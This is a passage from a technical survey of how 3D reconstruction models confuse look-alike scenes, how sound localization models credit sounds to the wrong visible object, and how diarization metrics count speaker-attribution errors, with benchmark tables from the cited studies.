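The researchers compared the two classifiers using ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen look-alike pair. Guessing gives 50%. They also set the threshold so that 99% of the accepted pairs were true, then counted how many of the true pairs were accepted. The table shows the results after both classifiers had trained on the landmarks and VisymScenes.

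| Test photographs | ROC-AUC, 2023 classifier | ROC-AUC, Doppelgangers++ | True pairs kept, 2023 classifier | True pairs kept, Doppelgangers++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 94.7% | 98.1% | 61% | 64% |
| VisymScenes | 92.1% | 99.0% | 62% | 90% |
| Mapillary street scenes, not used in training | 70.1% | 95.8% | 0% | 74% |

The new features account for most of the improvement on street scenes. When both classifiers were trained only on landmarks, the older one scored 58.1% on street scenes, little better than guessing, and Doppelgangers++ scored 94.4%. Adding VisymScenes to the training data raised the Doppelgangers++ score only to 95.8%, but it raised the share of true pairs kept at 99% precision from 31% to 74%. This second gain matters more for reconstruction, because the model needs enough links to hold together and almost none of them can be false.

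### Measuring a fold with GPS

A 3D model that wrongly merges look-alike places can still look tidy, so Xiangli and colleagues checked their models against GPS positions. They shifted, rotated and scaled each model to bring as many estimated camera positions as possible close to the recorded ones, then calculated the share that fit. If the model puts half the cameras on the wrong side of a building, no single alignment can fit both halves.

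The table shows this share for five of the 21 scenes they tested.

| Scene | COLMAP alone | With the 2023 classifier | With Doppelgangers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Nevsky Cathedral | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Arc de Triomphe | 70% | 97% | 99% |
| Church on Spilled Blood | 54% | 88% | 96% |
| Belvedere, Vienna | 52% | 45% | 87% |
| One VisymScenes site | 82% | 71% | 91% |

Doppelgangers++ had the highest share, or tied for it, in all 21 scenes, with a threshold of 0.8 throughout. The 2023 classifier needed a threshold of 0.97 for the Church on Spilled Blood and 0.6 for two other landmarks. GPS errors vary by place, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

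Removing links can also split a model. The Church on Spilled Blood came out as two models, with 157 and 106 photographs. Each can be correct, but the program can no longer position them relative to each other. Xiangli and colleagues claim that their method places more photographs than the 2023 classifier in every scene, but their own results contradict this for two scenes. At York Minster, their method placed 490 photographs and the older classifier placed 562.

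### VGGT: cameras and geometry in one pass

Newer systems have no separate matching step. VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer) takes from one to hundreds of photographs and predicts all the cameras and the 3D scene in a single pass. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces its successor, describes the original design. The network divides each photograph into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It adds a camera token for each photograph, then alternates between layers in which tokens exchange information only within their own photograph and layers in which they exchange it across all the photographs.

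A small network at the end turns the camera tokens into each camera's position, direction and field of view. Other parts of VGGT predict a distance and a 3D point for every pixel. VGGT is trained by comparing these outputs with known scenes, without programmed rules for matching or epipolar lines.

This makes a false match harder to remove, because there is no list of links to prune. VGGT also returns only one pose per camera. Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) point out in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* that VGGT reports a confidence for each pixel's depth and 3D point but none for the camera's pose. A user therefore can't tell how much more likely the chosen pose is than the next best alternative.

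*Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (2026) reports that one-pass models often merge different parts of symmetric scenes. In its own method, Doppelgangers++ first removes pairs of photographs that don't show the same surface. One-pass models then reconstruct parts of the scene, and a traditional program joins them. The method correctly reconstructed a building with four similar sides.

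### Identical bottles and uneven light

In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (December 2025), Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues tested how VGGT handles near-exact aliases. They rendered scenes with several copies of the same object arranged in a circle. In the hardest scenes, the objects were themselves symmetric, such as bottles and vases. They gave VGGT two pictures of each scene and compared it with two conventional methods, one of which used a neural network to match points.

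When the light was uneven, the objects cast shadows that broke the symmetry. The conventional methods still couldn't find reliable matches, but VGGT did comparatively well. When both the objects and the lighting were fully symmetric, all the methods failed. If six identical bottles stand in an evenly lit circle, moving the camera a sixth of the way around the circle gives the same picture. Six camera positions then fit the picture equally well, so no network could determine which one is correct.

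The experiment shows that VGGT can use faint cues that ordinary matching ignores. But shadows help only if they stay the same between pictures. In a separate test, the researchers changed the lighting in only one of the two pictures. VGGT failed more often when the new light came from directly above, which removed the shadows, or had strong, uneven colours. It did well when they changed both pictures the same way. Shadows may therefore help less with tourist photographs, which people take at different hours and in different weather.

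### Photographs that connect the two sides

More photographs can resolve an ambiguity if they show what lies between the look-alike places. *MVDG* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a VisymScenes site with repeated patterns. VGGT reconstructed the scene correctly from eight photographs, six from one group of viewpoints and two from another. Some of these photographs showed the area in between. When VGGT was given only one photograph from each group, it merged the two views into a single false scene.

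This single example doesn't establish a success rate, but it is easy to explain. Two pictures of similar façades fit two arrangements about equally well. A third picture that shows a corner and parts of both façades fits only one arrangement. More pictures taken from straight in front might still fit both.

Srinivasan and Nordström compared VGGT's estimates for the same 2,304 pairs of landmark photographs as it processed more photographs at a time. The share of pairs with a rotation error above 5° fell from 3.6% with 2 photographs to 1.4% with 4, 0.5% with 8 and 0.3% with 16. However, most of the large errors in their landmark tests came from pairs that barely overlapped, so these results provide little evidence about look-alikes.

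Photographs taken too far apart can cause the opposite error, in which VGGT turns one building into several. In *When Wider Views Fail*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave VGGT ten images from a path around the Transamerica Pyramid in San Francisco and scored how closely the resulting surface matched a reference model. The score was 61% when the path covered a quarter of a circle, 20% for half a circle and 9% for a full circle. On the wider paths, VGGT reconstructed displaced copies of the building in the same scene.

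VGGT-Ω, which was trained on 15 times as much labelled data as earlier models, scored 95% on the full circle. VGGT-Ω also produced the reference model, from 70 images, which may have favoured it. The score compares surfaces rather than camera positions, so a model that swapped two similar faces of a building would still score almost as high. Li and colleagues tested only two buildings.

### Comparing many photographs at once

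A classifier that compares two photographs at a time can't use a third photograph that connects them. Checking every pair is also slow. Doppelgangers++ took 165 milliseconds per pair in Xiao and colleagues' tests, so it would take about 23 hours to check all 499,500 pairs in a set of 1,000 photographs.

MVDG, published in October 2026, is designed to solve both problems. It runs a group of photographs through an unchanged VGGT and summarizes each photograph as a list of numbers. For any two photographs, a small network takes both lists, their differences and their products, and estimates the probability that the photographs show the same surface. A second small network predicts whether the remaining layers would change the current answer. If it predicts no change, the program stops early. Xiao and colleagues report that this reduces running time by about 40%.

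The table compares MVDG with Doppelgangers++ on two sets of pairs. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that show the same surface. SALAD is a program that recognizes places from their overall appearance.

| Classifier | VisymScenes, accuracy / precision | Doppelgangers++ benchmark, accuracy / precision |
|---|---|---|
| SALAD | 81.0% / 77.0% | 62.3% / 58.9% |
| Doppelgangers++ | 93.6% / 91.0% | 93.7% / 97.0% |
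| MVDG | 94.4% / 92.2% | 88.9% / 87.7% |

On VisymScenes, MVDG's lead is 27 of the 3,180 pairs. Stopping early raised its accuracy to 95.0%, but the researchers appear to have chosen the stopping rule from results on the same test set. MVDG was clearly worse on the other benchmark, where its drop in precision is more serious than its drop in accuracy. It would wrongly accept about 63 of 500 look-alike pairs, compared with 14 for Doppelgangers++.

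Xiao and colleagues suspect that faulty labels caused part of this gap. The landmark labels use rough compass directions, and they show two pairs that have opposite labels even though the views in each are about 45° apart. Doppelgangers++ also learned from these labels, so label errors can't explain the whole gap. But MVDG spreads each label over a group of photographs, which may make the errors worse.

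Xiao and colleagues filtered photographs of nine landmarks with MVDG and with Doppelgangers++, then built full 3D models from the results. The camera poses were about equally accurate for seven landmarks, and MVDG did better on the other two. For the Rialto Bridge in Venice, the strictest accuracy score was 0.44 with MVDG and 0.07 with Doppelgangers++. For Big Ben, the most lenient score was 0.75 with MVDG and 0.51 with Doppelgangers++.

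It isn't clear how much of this comes from looking at many photographs together. Training the same network on groups of photographs instead of pairs raised the share of cameras placed correctly only from 75.8% to 77.0%. MVDG still has trouble with extreme close-ups, pictures from different seasons, and pairs with almost no visible differences.

*XDG* (2026) still compares images in pairs but uses less computation for each comparison. It makes small adjustments to the depth network Depth Anything 3 and classifies each pair using the network's camera tokens. XDG is about as accurate as the best existing method and more than three times as fast, which saves over 10 hours on some collections of several thousand images.

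### Predicting VGGT's failures from its activations

These classifiers need examples of look-alike places. In October 2026, Srinivasan and Nordström asked more broadly whether VGGT's activations show that its answer is wrong, whatever the cause. They left VGGT unchanged and used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. Because the probe can do little calculation of its own, a good result suggests that the information was already easy to read in the network.

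They tested VGGT on 903 image pairs from HardMatch, a set of deliberately difficult pairs, each with about 11 matching points marked by people. For each point in one image, they used VGGT's predicted cameras to draw the epipolar line in the other image and measured how far the matching point lay from it. They counted a pair as a failure if the median distance was more than 50 pixels, or about 5% of the image's width. VGGT failed on 34.9% of the pairs.

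The probe was trained on pairs with known outcomes and tested on types of scene not in its training data. ROC-AUC here measures how well a detector ranks failures above successes. The next table compares the probe with VGGT's most informative output, its confidence in its 3D points.

| Measure | VGGT's confidence | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, all pairs | 79.7% | 93.5% |
| ROC-AUC, the half VGGT was most confident about | 69.9% | 90.0% |
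| ROC-AUC, look-alike pairs | 92% | 92% |
| Failures caught | 68.3% | 87.6% |
| False alarms among flagged pairs | 38.6% | 21.1% |

In one example, VGGT received an aerial and a ground-level view of the same gate. Its confidence was higher than for 74% of the other pairs, but its error was 141 pixels, and the probe gave an 83% probability of failure. A classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs reached only 77.7%, so the probe was using information that the outputs don't contain. There was a similar gap in a second model, π³, where predicting failure from confidence reached 62.2% and a probe reached 91.7%.

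### Leaving out the doubtful pairs

A program can use these scores to abstain, for example by asking for another photograph when a pair looks unreliable. For each detector, Srinivasan and Nordström kept the half of the pairs that it scored as most reliable. Of the pairs kept using the probe, 3.8% (about 17) were failures, compared with 12.4% (about 56) of those kept using VGGT's confidence.

VGGT was right on about 588 of the 903 pairs, and the half chosen by the probe contains about 434 of them, so by abstaining on the rest the program would discard about 154 correct answers. This may be acceptable if the program can easily get another view, but not if the discarded pairs are the only links between two parts of a scene.

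Switching to another method may be simpler than predicting when VGGT will fail. LoMa, a program designed for matching points, scored 50.8% on an accuracy measure where VGGT scored 19.9%. Always choosing the better of the two would have raised the score only to 52.1%, so the probe could add almost nothing. Discarding doubtful links also made little difference in ordinary landmark collections, because fewer than 2% of the links were badly wrong and a standard averaging method already handled most of those. Removing the 10% of links that the probe rated least reliable reduced the average rotation error only from 0.70° to 0.66°.

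### Where the signal appears

Srinivasan and Nordström trained a separate probe on each layer to see where the warning signal arises. The first part of VGGT processes each photograph on its own, and no probe on those layers scored above 65.2%. The next part combines the photographs, but the score stayed between 63% and 66% for its first ten blocks. It rose to 69% after block 11, 81% after block 12, 88% after block 13 and 93% after block 15, then stayed near that level to the end.

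Bratulić and colleagues found that, at about the same depth in the network, VGGT changes how it matches points. The early layers match parts of the same kind, so they may match one chair leg to a different one. Between about layers 10 and 16, many units match the correct points instead, and the geometry of the two cameras becomes readable at around layers 12 to 14. Disabling just four of the matching units in one of these layers made the camera estimates much worse.

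Together, these results suggest that the signal appears while VGGT is fitting the views together. Srinivasan and Nordström propose that the activations contain evidence of a poor fit, and that the part of the model that outputs the cameras then discards it. This is plausible, but a probe shows only that the information is present, not whether VGGT uses it, and the probe can't supply the correct pose.

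### Failures that were not aliases

Most of the difficult pairs were hard for reasons other than look-alike structures, such as large changes of viewpoint, different seasons and lighting, or a photograph being paired with a drawing. The probe's advantage was greatest where appearance changed most. On drawings, for example, it scored 95%, compared with 77% for VGGT's confidence. Of the categories with enough pairs to compare, look-alikes were the only one in which the probe had no advantage.

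That result is less discouraging than it sounds, because VGGT's confidence was already a good warning there. When the network merges two similar structures, its confidence may fall at pixels where the details don't fit, though nobody has tested this explanation. It is also unclear whether the warning would work on the two sides of a building, because HardMatch has no negative controls, which would be pairs of pictures with no surface in common.

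The look-alike classifiers provide more direct evidence about aliases. MASt3R merges similar places, yet Doppelgangers++ can separate them using MASt3R's activations, with an ROC-AUC of 99% on VisymScenes. The added classifiers are more powerful than a linear probe, so some of the separation may come from the classifiers rather than the activations. Xiao and colleagues also tried different layers of VGGT in an early version of MVDG. Accuracy on test pairs was 52% with layer 4 alone, 66% when they added layer 11, 70% with layer 17 and 76% with layer 23. The probing study also found little useful information in the early layers.

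A general failure probe may not be enough to detect look-alikes. When Srinivasan and Nordström applied theirs to indoor scenes, it reached 79.5% on rotation errors but only 44.2% on a set made up almost entirely of errors in the direction of movement between two nearby cameras. A new probe trained on indoor scenes reached 91.0% on the same set, so the information was present, but in a form that the first probe had not been trained to detect. Running the original probe on front-and-back pairs from the Doppelgangers test set would show whether it fails in the same way on buildings.

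## Models that credit a sound to the wrong visible object

Microphone arrays infer a sound's direction from phase differences. In visual sound source localization, a model instead takes an image and a short recording and tries to mark the object that made the sound. It can mark the wrong object when several are visible, or mark an object when the real source is out of view or there is no sound.

### Comparing a sound with each part of a picture

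Most models use two networks, as Juanola, Morais and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Silence and Noise for Visual Sound Source Localization*, explain. One network turns the recording into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The other divides the image into a grid and turns each region into a vector of the same length. The program then compares the sound vector a with each region's vector v:

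S(a, v) = a · v / ( |a| |v| )

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The program marks every region whose similarity exceeds a threshold. If a bark scores 0.5 with the region that contains a dog, 0.2 with the one that contains a cat and 0.1 with the one that contains a sofa, a threshold of 0.4 marks only the dog.

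Training pairs each video frame with its own soundtrack as a match and with another video's soundtrack as a mismatch. It raises the similarity between frame and soundtrack in matching pairs and lowers it in mismatched ones. Over many videos, the network learns that dogs go with barking and guitars with strumming, without anyone having to outline the objects.

The network also learns a prior that favours prominent objects, because the source is visible, large and near the centre in most training videos. It has to use the sound to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, but it can compare that sound with the most prominent object every time. Training also includes no examples, such as silence, where the sound fits nothing in any picture.

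### Benchmarks that a model can solve without sound

If the sound source is nearly always the obvious object, a test set can't show whether a model uses the sound. *Unveiling Visual Biases in Audio-Visual Localization Benchmarks* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) examined two widely used sets. For VGG-SS, which has 5,158 ten-second clips of everyday scenes, annotators said they could identify the source from the picture alone in nearly 90% of 300 random clips. In a similar check of Epic-Sounding-Object, a set of first-person kitchen videos, the figure was above 90%.

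Chen and colleagues then tested models that received no sound. On VGG-SS, they asked MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model, to draw a box around the most likely source. An answer counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the labelled box was at least half of the total area the two covered. MiniGPT-v2 got 48.9% right. The best audio-visual model trained without outlined objects got 39.5%, and another that had trained on about 80% of the test clips got 48.8% on the rest. On the kitchen videos, a program that only detects hands touching objects scored 43.3% under a looser rule, compared with 38.7% for the best audio-visual model. Without extra training on first-person video, the hand detector scored 32.5%.

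These results show that a high score on either set is weak evidence that a model uses the sound, but they don't prove that sound is useless for the task. Part of MiniGPT-v2's lead may come from tighter boxes, because it had been trained to draw boxes on labelled photographs, while most of its rivals had not been trained on outlined objects. MiniGPT-v2 failed mainly when objects looked alike, when several objects could have made the sound, or when only movement identified the source. Chen and colleagues suggest removing the clips that a vision-only model can solve.

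### Silence, noise and off-screen sounds

A more direct test is a negative control, such as a silent recording, for which the model should mark nothing. In *A Critical Assessment of Visual Sound Source Localization Models Including Negative Audio*, Juanola, Haro and Fuentes (2024) ran such controls on seven models, using VGG-SS and a set of 3,242 computer-generated scenes, each with two objects that make sounds. They paired every image with its own sound, silence, random noise and an off-screen sound. The off-screen sound always came from a different broad category, such as an animal sound for a picture of a vehicle.

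The usual scoring methods always mark some part of the image as the source of the sound. One marks the top half of the pixels, and another marks as many pixels as the true object covers, which isn't known in practice. Juanola and colleagues therefore set one fixed threshold per model for all images. They used three types of control, which were silence, noise and off-screen sounds, and recorded the highest similarity anywhere in the picture for each control. For each type, they found the value that three quarters of the controls stayed below, and they used the highest of the three values as the threshold. They set the threshold on VGG-SS and reused it on the generated scenes. The model RCGrad rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so they gave it a threshold of 0.75, and it marks something for every sound.

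The table shows results on VGG-SS. The first two columns are scores out of 100 for how well the marked area overlaps the true source. The last three show the average share of the picture that the model wrongly marked.

| Model | Score, object size known | Score, one threshold | Silence | Noise | Off-screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCGrad | 37.1 | 11.7 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| LVS | 38.6 | 2.3 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
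| EZ-VSL | 44.7 | 12.8 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| FNAC | 48.0 | 12.7 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| SLAVC | 49.6 | 18.3 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| SSL-TIE | 49.9 | 18.7 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| SSL-Align | 53.1 | 16.7 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

For every model except RCGrad, the threshold guarantees that at least three quarters of the controls produce no mark, so a small average for the wrongly marked area can come from larger marks in the remaining controls. An average of 2% could mean a mark covering 8% of the picture in one control out of four. The threshold also lowers the results in the second column. For most models, the true sound often produced a similarity no higher than silence or an unrelated sound did, so a threshold that rejects the controls also rejects many correct answers. Part of the drop comes from no longer telling the program how large the object is.

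In a generated picture of a man and a ukulele, LVS marked almost the same region for the man's voice, the ukulele and silence. RCGrad marked the same region for all five recordings. SSL-TIE marked part of the correct object for both the voice and the ukulele, and marked nothing for the three control recordings.

Models that train on outlined objects have the same bias. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio-Visual Segmentation Models Truly Segment Sounding Objects?*, tested models that trace the exact outline of a sounding object. Given a picture of an ambulance, existing models outlined it whether the audio was its siren, silence, noise or an unrelated sound.

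### Training on silence and noise

Models may mark objects during silence because their training never included silence. In their 2025 follow-up, Juanola and colleagues therefore paired every training image with silence and with random noise, as well as with its own sound. For the silence and noise pairs, they added a penalty equal to the sum of the squared similarities across the picture, which pushes every region's similarity towards zero. They built the resulting model, SSL-SaN, on SSL-TIE.

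The table compares three models trained without labels, each scored at one fixed threshold. The generated scenes are a corrected version, because some of the original recordings contained music or other sounds that didn't match the picture. The follow-up's scores for older models differ from the 2024 scores, so the two tables aren't comparable.

| Model and test set | Score | Silence | Noise | Off-screen |
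|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-TIE, VGG-SS | 27.8 | 0.78% | 0.68% | 2.50% |
| SSL-Align, VGG-SS | 25.4 | 1.18% | 0.28% | 0.63% |
| SSL-SaN, VGG-SS | 29.6 | 0.01% | 0.00% | 1.72% |
| SSL-TIE, generated scenes | 16.4 | 0.49% | 0.40% | 3.03% |
| SSL-Align, generated scenes | 17.1 | 3.33% | 0.55% | 0.70% |
| SSL-SaN, generated scenes | 19.1 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.09% |

SSL-SaN almost never marked anything when the audio was silence or noise, and it became slightly better at locating real sounds. Training took about 105 hours instead of 55.

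Most of the improvement came from the penalty. On a third test set, the network marked 2.5% of the picture during silence when trained without the new pairs, 1.8% when trained with them but without the penalty, and 0.05% with both. Li and colleagues likewise argue, from work with their segmentation programs, that adding mismatched pairs is not enough by itself, and they use a classifier to teach the network which sounds and pictures belong together.

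Off-screen sounds remained the hardest control for SSL-SaN. On the third test set, the wrongly marked area fell only from 1.00% to 0.95%. Silence and random noise are probably easier because they vary so little that the network can learn to ignore them without learning anything about objects such as dogs or guitars. An off-screen sound is a real sound with an informative vector that can resemble a visible object's. When Juanola and colleagues used a picture of a bus and a chicken to search for matching sounds, one of SSL-SaN's top four results was a tractor.

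The off-screen test is also easier than real life because the sound always comes from a different broad category than any visible object. The experiments never paired a picture of a silent dog with the bark of another dog outside the frame. A model that compares only the kind of sound with the kind of object would mark the silent dog as the source, because the two match.

Training on labelled photographs may strengthen the bias. A version of SSL-Align whose image network was first trained to classify labelled photographs scored 34.5 on VGG-SS, well above SSL-SaN. But for all three controls, it marked more of the picture than the version trained without labels. Juanola and colleagues suspect that it relies more on what looks like an object.

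### People and models under conflicting cues

To find out what happens when sound and picture disagree, Jia, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Sound, Hearing Sight*, compared models with 15 people. They took photographs of everyday scenes, chose a position for the source, and simulated what each ear of a listener facing the picture would receive. There were six conditions:

- **Matching:** a bark comes from the dog in the picture.
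- **Conflicting:** the bark comes from the cat's position, and a silent dog is elsewhere in the picture.
- **No visible match:** the bark comes from the cat's position, and there is no dog.
- **Sound only:** the picture is blank or random noise.
- **Picture only:** the recording is silent or random noise. Only the models took this test.
- **Several candidates:** the picture has two to five dogs, and one of them barks.

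People wore headphones and clicked where they thought the sound came from. For a model, the researchers used the peak of its similarity map as its answer. An answer was correct if it fell on the object at the sound's true position. The table shows accuracy for people and for IS3, which appears to be SSL-Align under another name. Medium objects cover 5–15% of the picture and large ones 15–30%.

| Condition | People, medium | IS3, medium | People, large | IS3, large |
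|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 56.6% | 13.5% | 69.3% | 31.0% |
| Conflicting | 39.5% | 7.9% | 47.1% | 14.5% |
| No visible match | 35.3% | 11.0% | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| Sound only, grey picture | 30.3% | 5.2% | 45.6% | 9.4% |
| Random guess | 9.5% | 9.5% | 21.9% | 21.9% |

IS3 was less accurate than random guessing when the cues conflicted. Marking the silent dog would produce this result, because a random guess sometimes lands on the cat. When the picture had no dog, IS3 was about as accurate as random guessing.

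The comparison is unfair to the existing models in one respect, because they accept only one audio channel. Jia and colleagues therefore averaged the two channels, which removes most of the information about direction. This left the models with almost no way to locate the sound in the conflicting and sound-only conditions, while people could compare the sound reaching each ear. The gap between people and models in the matching condition is stronger evidence of a weakness in the models, because recognizing a bark and finding the dog should be enough there.

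The picture-only condition shows the prior. In 32% of pictures with medium objects, IS3's peak during silence fell on an object of a kind that makes sounds, far more often than chance. The figure rose to 58% with random noise, which carries no more information about the source than silence does.

Both people and models found larger objects easier to locate, but IS3 had particular trouble with small ones. In the matching condition, it found 4.3% of small sources, while people found 32.9%. Jia and colleagues attribute this to training sets in which the source is usually large and central. In one of their examples, IS3 missed a barking dog in the top right corner.

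### Training with two channels

Jia and colleagues then trained IS3 further on their simulated scenes. One version received the averaged channel, and the other, a stereo version, had an extra layer that combined the left and right channels. In the matching condition, the stereo version found 19.3% of small sources and 52.2% of large ones. For medium sources, it scored 14.7% with conflicting cues and 18.3% with no visible match, so it did worse when a silent object matching the sound was visible than when there was none. In the sound-only condition, it still performed near chance.

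Averaged over five conditions, accuracy on medium objects was 17.9% for the original model, 25.6% after further training with one channel and 30.0% with two. The new training scenes therefore contributed more than the second channel. The test scenes came from the same simulator as the new training scenes, which favours both retrained versions. The averages are also doubtful, because in the study's detailed results the original model's accuracy on medium objects is at most 13.5% in each of these conditions.

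People were more accurate horizontally than vertically, with clicks falling within 6 degrees of the source in 52.1% and 31.5% of trials, respectively. The stereo version of the model showed a weaker form of this pattern, and the one-channel version did not. The simulation placed two virtual ears side by side, 17 cm apart, so moving a sound left or right changed the difference between its arrival times at the two ears, but moving it up or down did not.

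Even with two channels, the model often chose the wrong object from among similar ones. When several objects of the right kind were visible, the stereo version marked one of them in 89.5% of pictures with medium sources, but marked the right one in only 14.3%. Picking at random would have been right at least 18% of the time, so something other than the sound, perhaps size, apparently led the model to the wrong object. People did better, though the study gives two conflicting sets of figures for them.

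### Evidence that is missing or unused

When a depth camera loses a whole wavelength, the reading lacks the information needed to recover it. A silent recording has enough information to rule out every object in the picture, so a model that marks a dog anyway has failed to use its input. SSL-SaN confirms this, because a network of the same design marked no object after different training.

Other cases do resemble a physical alias. If two similar dogs are visible and one barks, a still picture and a single audio channel fit both dogs almost equally well. Echoes might favour one dog slightly, but better training can't help much with these inputs. A second audio channel separates the dogs if one is further to the left. Video can separate them too, because a dog's mouth moves in time with its bark. Similar evidence can help a transcription program credit words to the right speaker, but most of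 the models in these tests receive only one frame.

Scoring can hide these failures when two sources sound at once. According to *Whence the Voice?* (2026), scoring each source separately, instead of each frame as a whole, inflates the results. A model that marks the same object for both sounds gets half of the sources right but no frame completely right.

Large multimodal models that describe videos in words have a similar bias. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) blocked the flow of information inside such models and found that they rely mostly on the picture, even for questions about sound. When asked what could be heard in one clip, Qwen2.5-Omni described the clear sound of a helicopter that was visible but not audible. To find out where the words came from, the study gave the same text to the vision-language model that Qwen2.5-Omni was built on, which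 receives no audio. If both models predict the same next word, it probably came from the picture. The two models' predictions differed when the full model correctly reported a child speaking, so the full model does use the sound some of the time.

### Deciding whether the sound and the object belong together

A program can explicitly work out when to ignore the picture, rather than relying on a network to learn this. *Perception-Inspired Bayesian Causal Fusion for Audiovisual Source Localization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) presents such a method. The method comes from a theory of how people combine their senses, and it works on top of existing models without retraining them.

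A sound model first estimates what kind of sound is present and where it comes from. An object detector then lists the visible objects that could make such a sound. For each object, the program compares two explanations. If the object is the source, the estimated directions of the sound and the object should differ only by measurement error, which was typically 14.7° for sound and 5.5° for vision. If it isn't, the object could be in any direction. The program also uses a prior of 33%, which is how often the source was visible in training when the detector had found a suitable object. With one candidate object, the published formula gives these probabilities.

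| Angle between sound and object | Probability that the object is the source |
|---|---|
| 10° | 95% |
| 20° | 84% |
| 30° | 42% |
| 40° | 5% |

The program averages the direction estimated from sound alone with the direction estimated from sound and vision together, weighted by these probabilities. The next table shows the average error in direction for recordings made with four microphones, when the detector had found at least one suitable object.

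| Method | Source visible | Source off-screen | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 28.2° | 31.0° | 30.4° |
| Always combine with the nearest suitable object | 12.7° | 89.2° | 61.5° |
| Combine only if the directions differ by less than 20° | 26.2° | 31.0° | 29.6° |
| Weigh by probability | 25.4° | 31.2° | 29.5° |

Always using the picture more than halved the error for visible sources but nearly tripled it for off-screen ones. Weighing by probability avoided nearly all of the added off-screen error, but it kept less than a fifth of the improvement for visible sources and was barely better than the simple 20° rule. The sound model's estimated direction was probably often so far off that the program rejected the true source along with the false ones.

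On stereo recordings, Lee and colleagues compared their probability method with a network trained on sound and video together. The network had the lowest error overall, at 22.2° against 24.2° for the probability method. For visible sources, however, the network's error was 19.1°, compared with 16.6° for a model that used sound alone and 13.8° for the probability method. The probability method relies on direction and the kind of object, so it would still credit a bark to a silent dog if the barking dog were behind a fence in the same direction.

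## Transcripts that credit words to the wrong speaker

A program that transcribes a meeting has to decide who said each sentence, usually from sound alone. Diarization is the engineering term for working out who spoke when. A mistake can put one person's promise or reported symptom under another person's name.

### From a recording to names

*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps a program takes to work out who spoke when. One network finds the parts of the recording that contain speech. The program cuts these into short stretches, and a second network turns each stretch into a voice vector. Stretches spoken by the same person should produce similar vectors, so the program groups similar vectors and gives each group a label such as "speaker 1". To attach a name, it can compare the group with stored samples of known voices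 or use clues from the conversation.

The table shows how this can go wrong. The similarity scores are invented, and Ana is the speaker in every row.

| Stretch of Ana's speech | Similarity to Ana's group | Similarity to Ben's group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds, clear | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 3 seconds, clear | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 seconds ("yes, fine"), clear | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| The same 0.6 seconds with a door slam | 0.43 | 0.47 |

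Eight seconds of speech contain most of the sounds of a language, so the vector mainly reflects the voice. Half a second contains only a few sounds, so the vector depends heavily on which sounds they are. The margin shrinks from 0.47 to 0.04, and the slam is enough to reverse it, so the program attributes Ana's agreement to Ben.

A program can also fail to give a person a separate label. Sortformer, a network that labels speakers directly instead of grouping vectors, has only four labels, so a fifth speaker's words must be credited to someone else or left out. *Beyond DER* (2026) examined people whose speech a program had almost entirely missed in crowded recordings. In one set of telephone calls, the program had given nearly all of these people another speaker's label.

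### One error rate for three kinds of error

The standard measure is the diarization error rate:

error rate = (missed speech + false speech + speaker confusion) / total speech

Missed speech is speech that the program didn't detect, false speech is silence or noise that it labelled as speech, and speaker confusion is speech that it credited to the wrong person. All three are measured in seconds. The program's speaker labels are arbitrary, so the scorer first pairs them with the real speakers in whatever way gives the fewest errors. When two people talk at once, the total counts both people's speech.

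Suppose two programs process a recording with ten minutes of speech, in which people take turns.

| | Missed | False | Confusion | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 54 s | 6 s | 6 s | 11% |
| Program B | 6 s | 6 s | 54 s | 11% |

At 150 words a minute, program A credits about 15 words to the wrong person and program B about 135, although their headline rates are the same. Program A's missed speech may be fairly harmless, because Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that missed pieces last about a third of a second on average and mostly come from the edges of longer turns.

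Disagreement over how to label pauses can also inflate the reported error rate. In *Diarization Error Decomposition Under Pause Annotation Ambiguity* (2026), the open-source program DiariZen had an error rate of 25.4% on one set of meetings, but only 9.7 percentage points of that remained after the study excluded errors that depend on how annotators label pauses.

Speaker confusion doesn't include every misattributed word. If Ana and Ben talk over each other for ten seconds and the program reports only Ana, Ben's ten seconds count as missed speech, not as speaker confusion. A separate transcription program may still pick up Ben's words, which then appear under Ana's name.

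### Where the 11.2% comes from

In *PromptTTSD*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify the speakers in audiobooks from the text of the book instead of relying on current diarization systems. To explain why, they cite those systems' best overall error rate, 11.2%. The figure comes from Lanzendörfer and colleagues, who tested five diarization models on 196.6 hours of audio in five languages. About half of the audio was telephone calls, mostly between two people. PyannoteAI, a commercial service, had the lowest overall rate, which ranged from 6.6% for English to 14.3% for Spanish. DiariZen came second with 13.3%.

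Lanzendörfer and colleagues chart the three parts of the 11.2% but don't give a figure for speaker confusion. They report that missed speech was the largest source of error across the models, followed by confusion. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested Precision-2, the model behind PyannoteAI's service, on harder recordings of office meetings. They measured an error rate of 25.4%, of which 9.6 points, or 38%, were confusion. If the same share applied to the 11.2%, about 4 points would be confusion, but the recordings and scoring rules differ.

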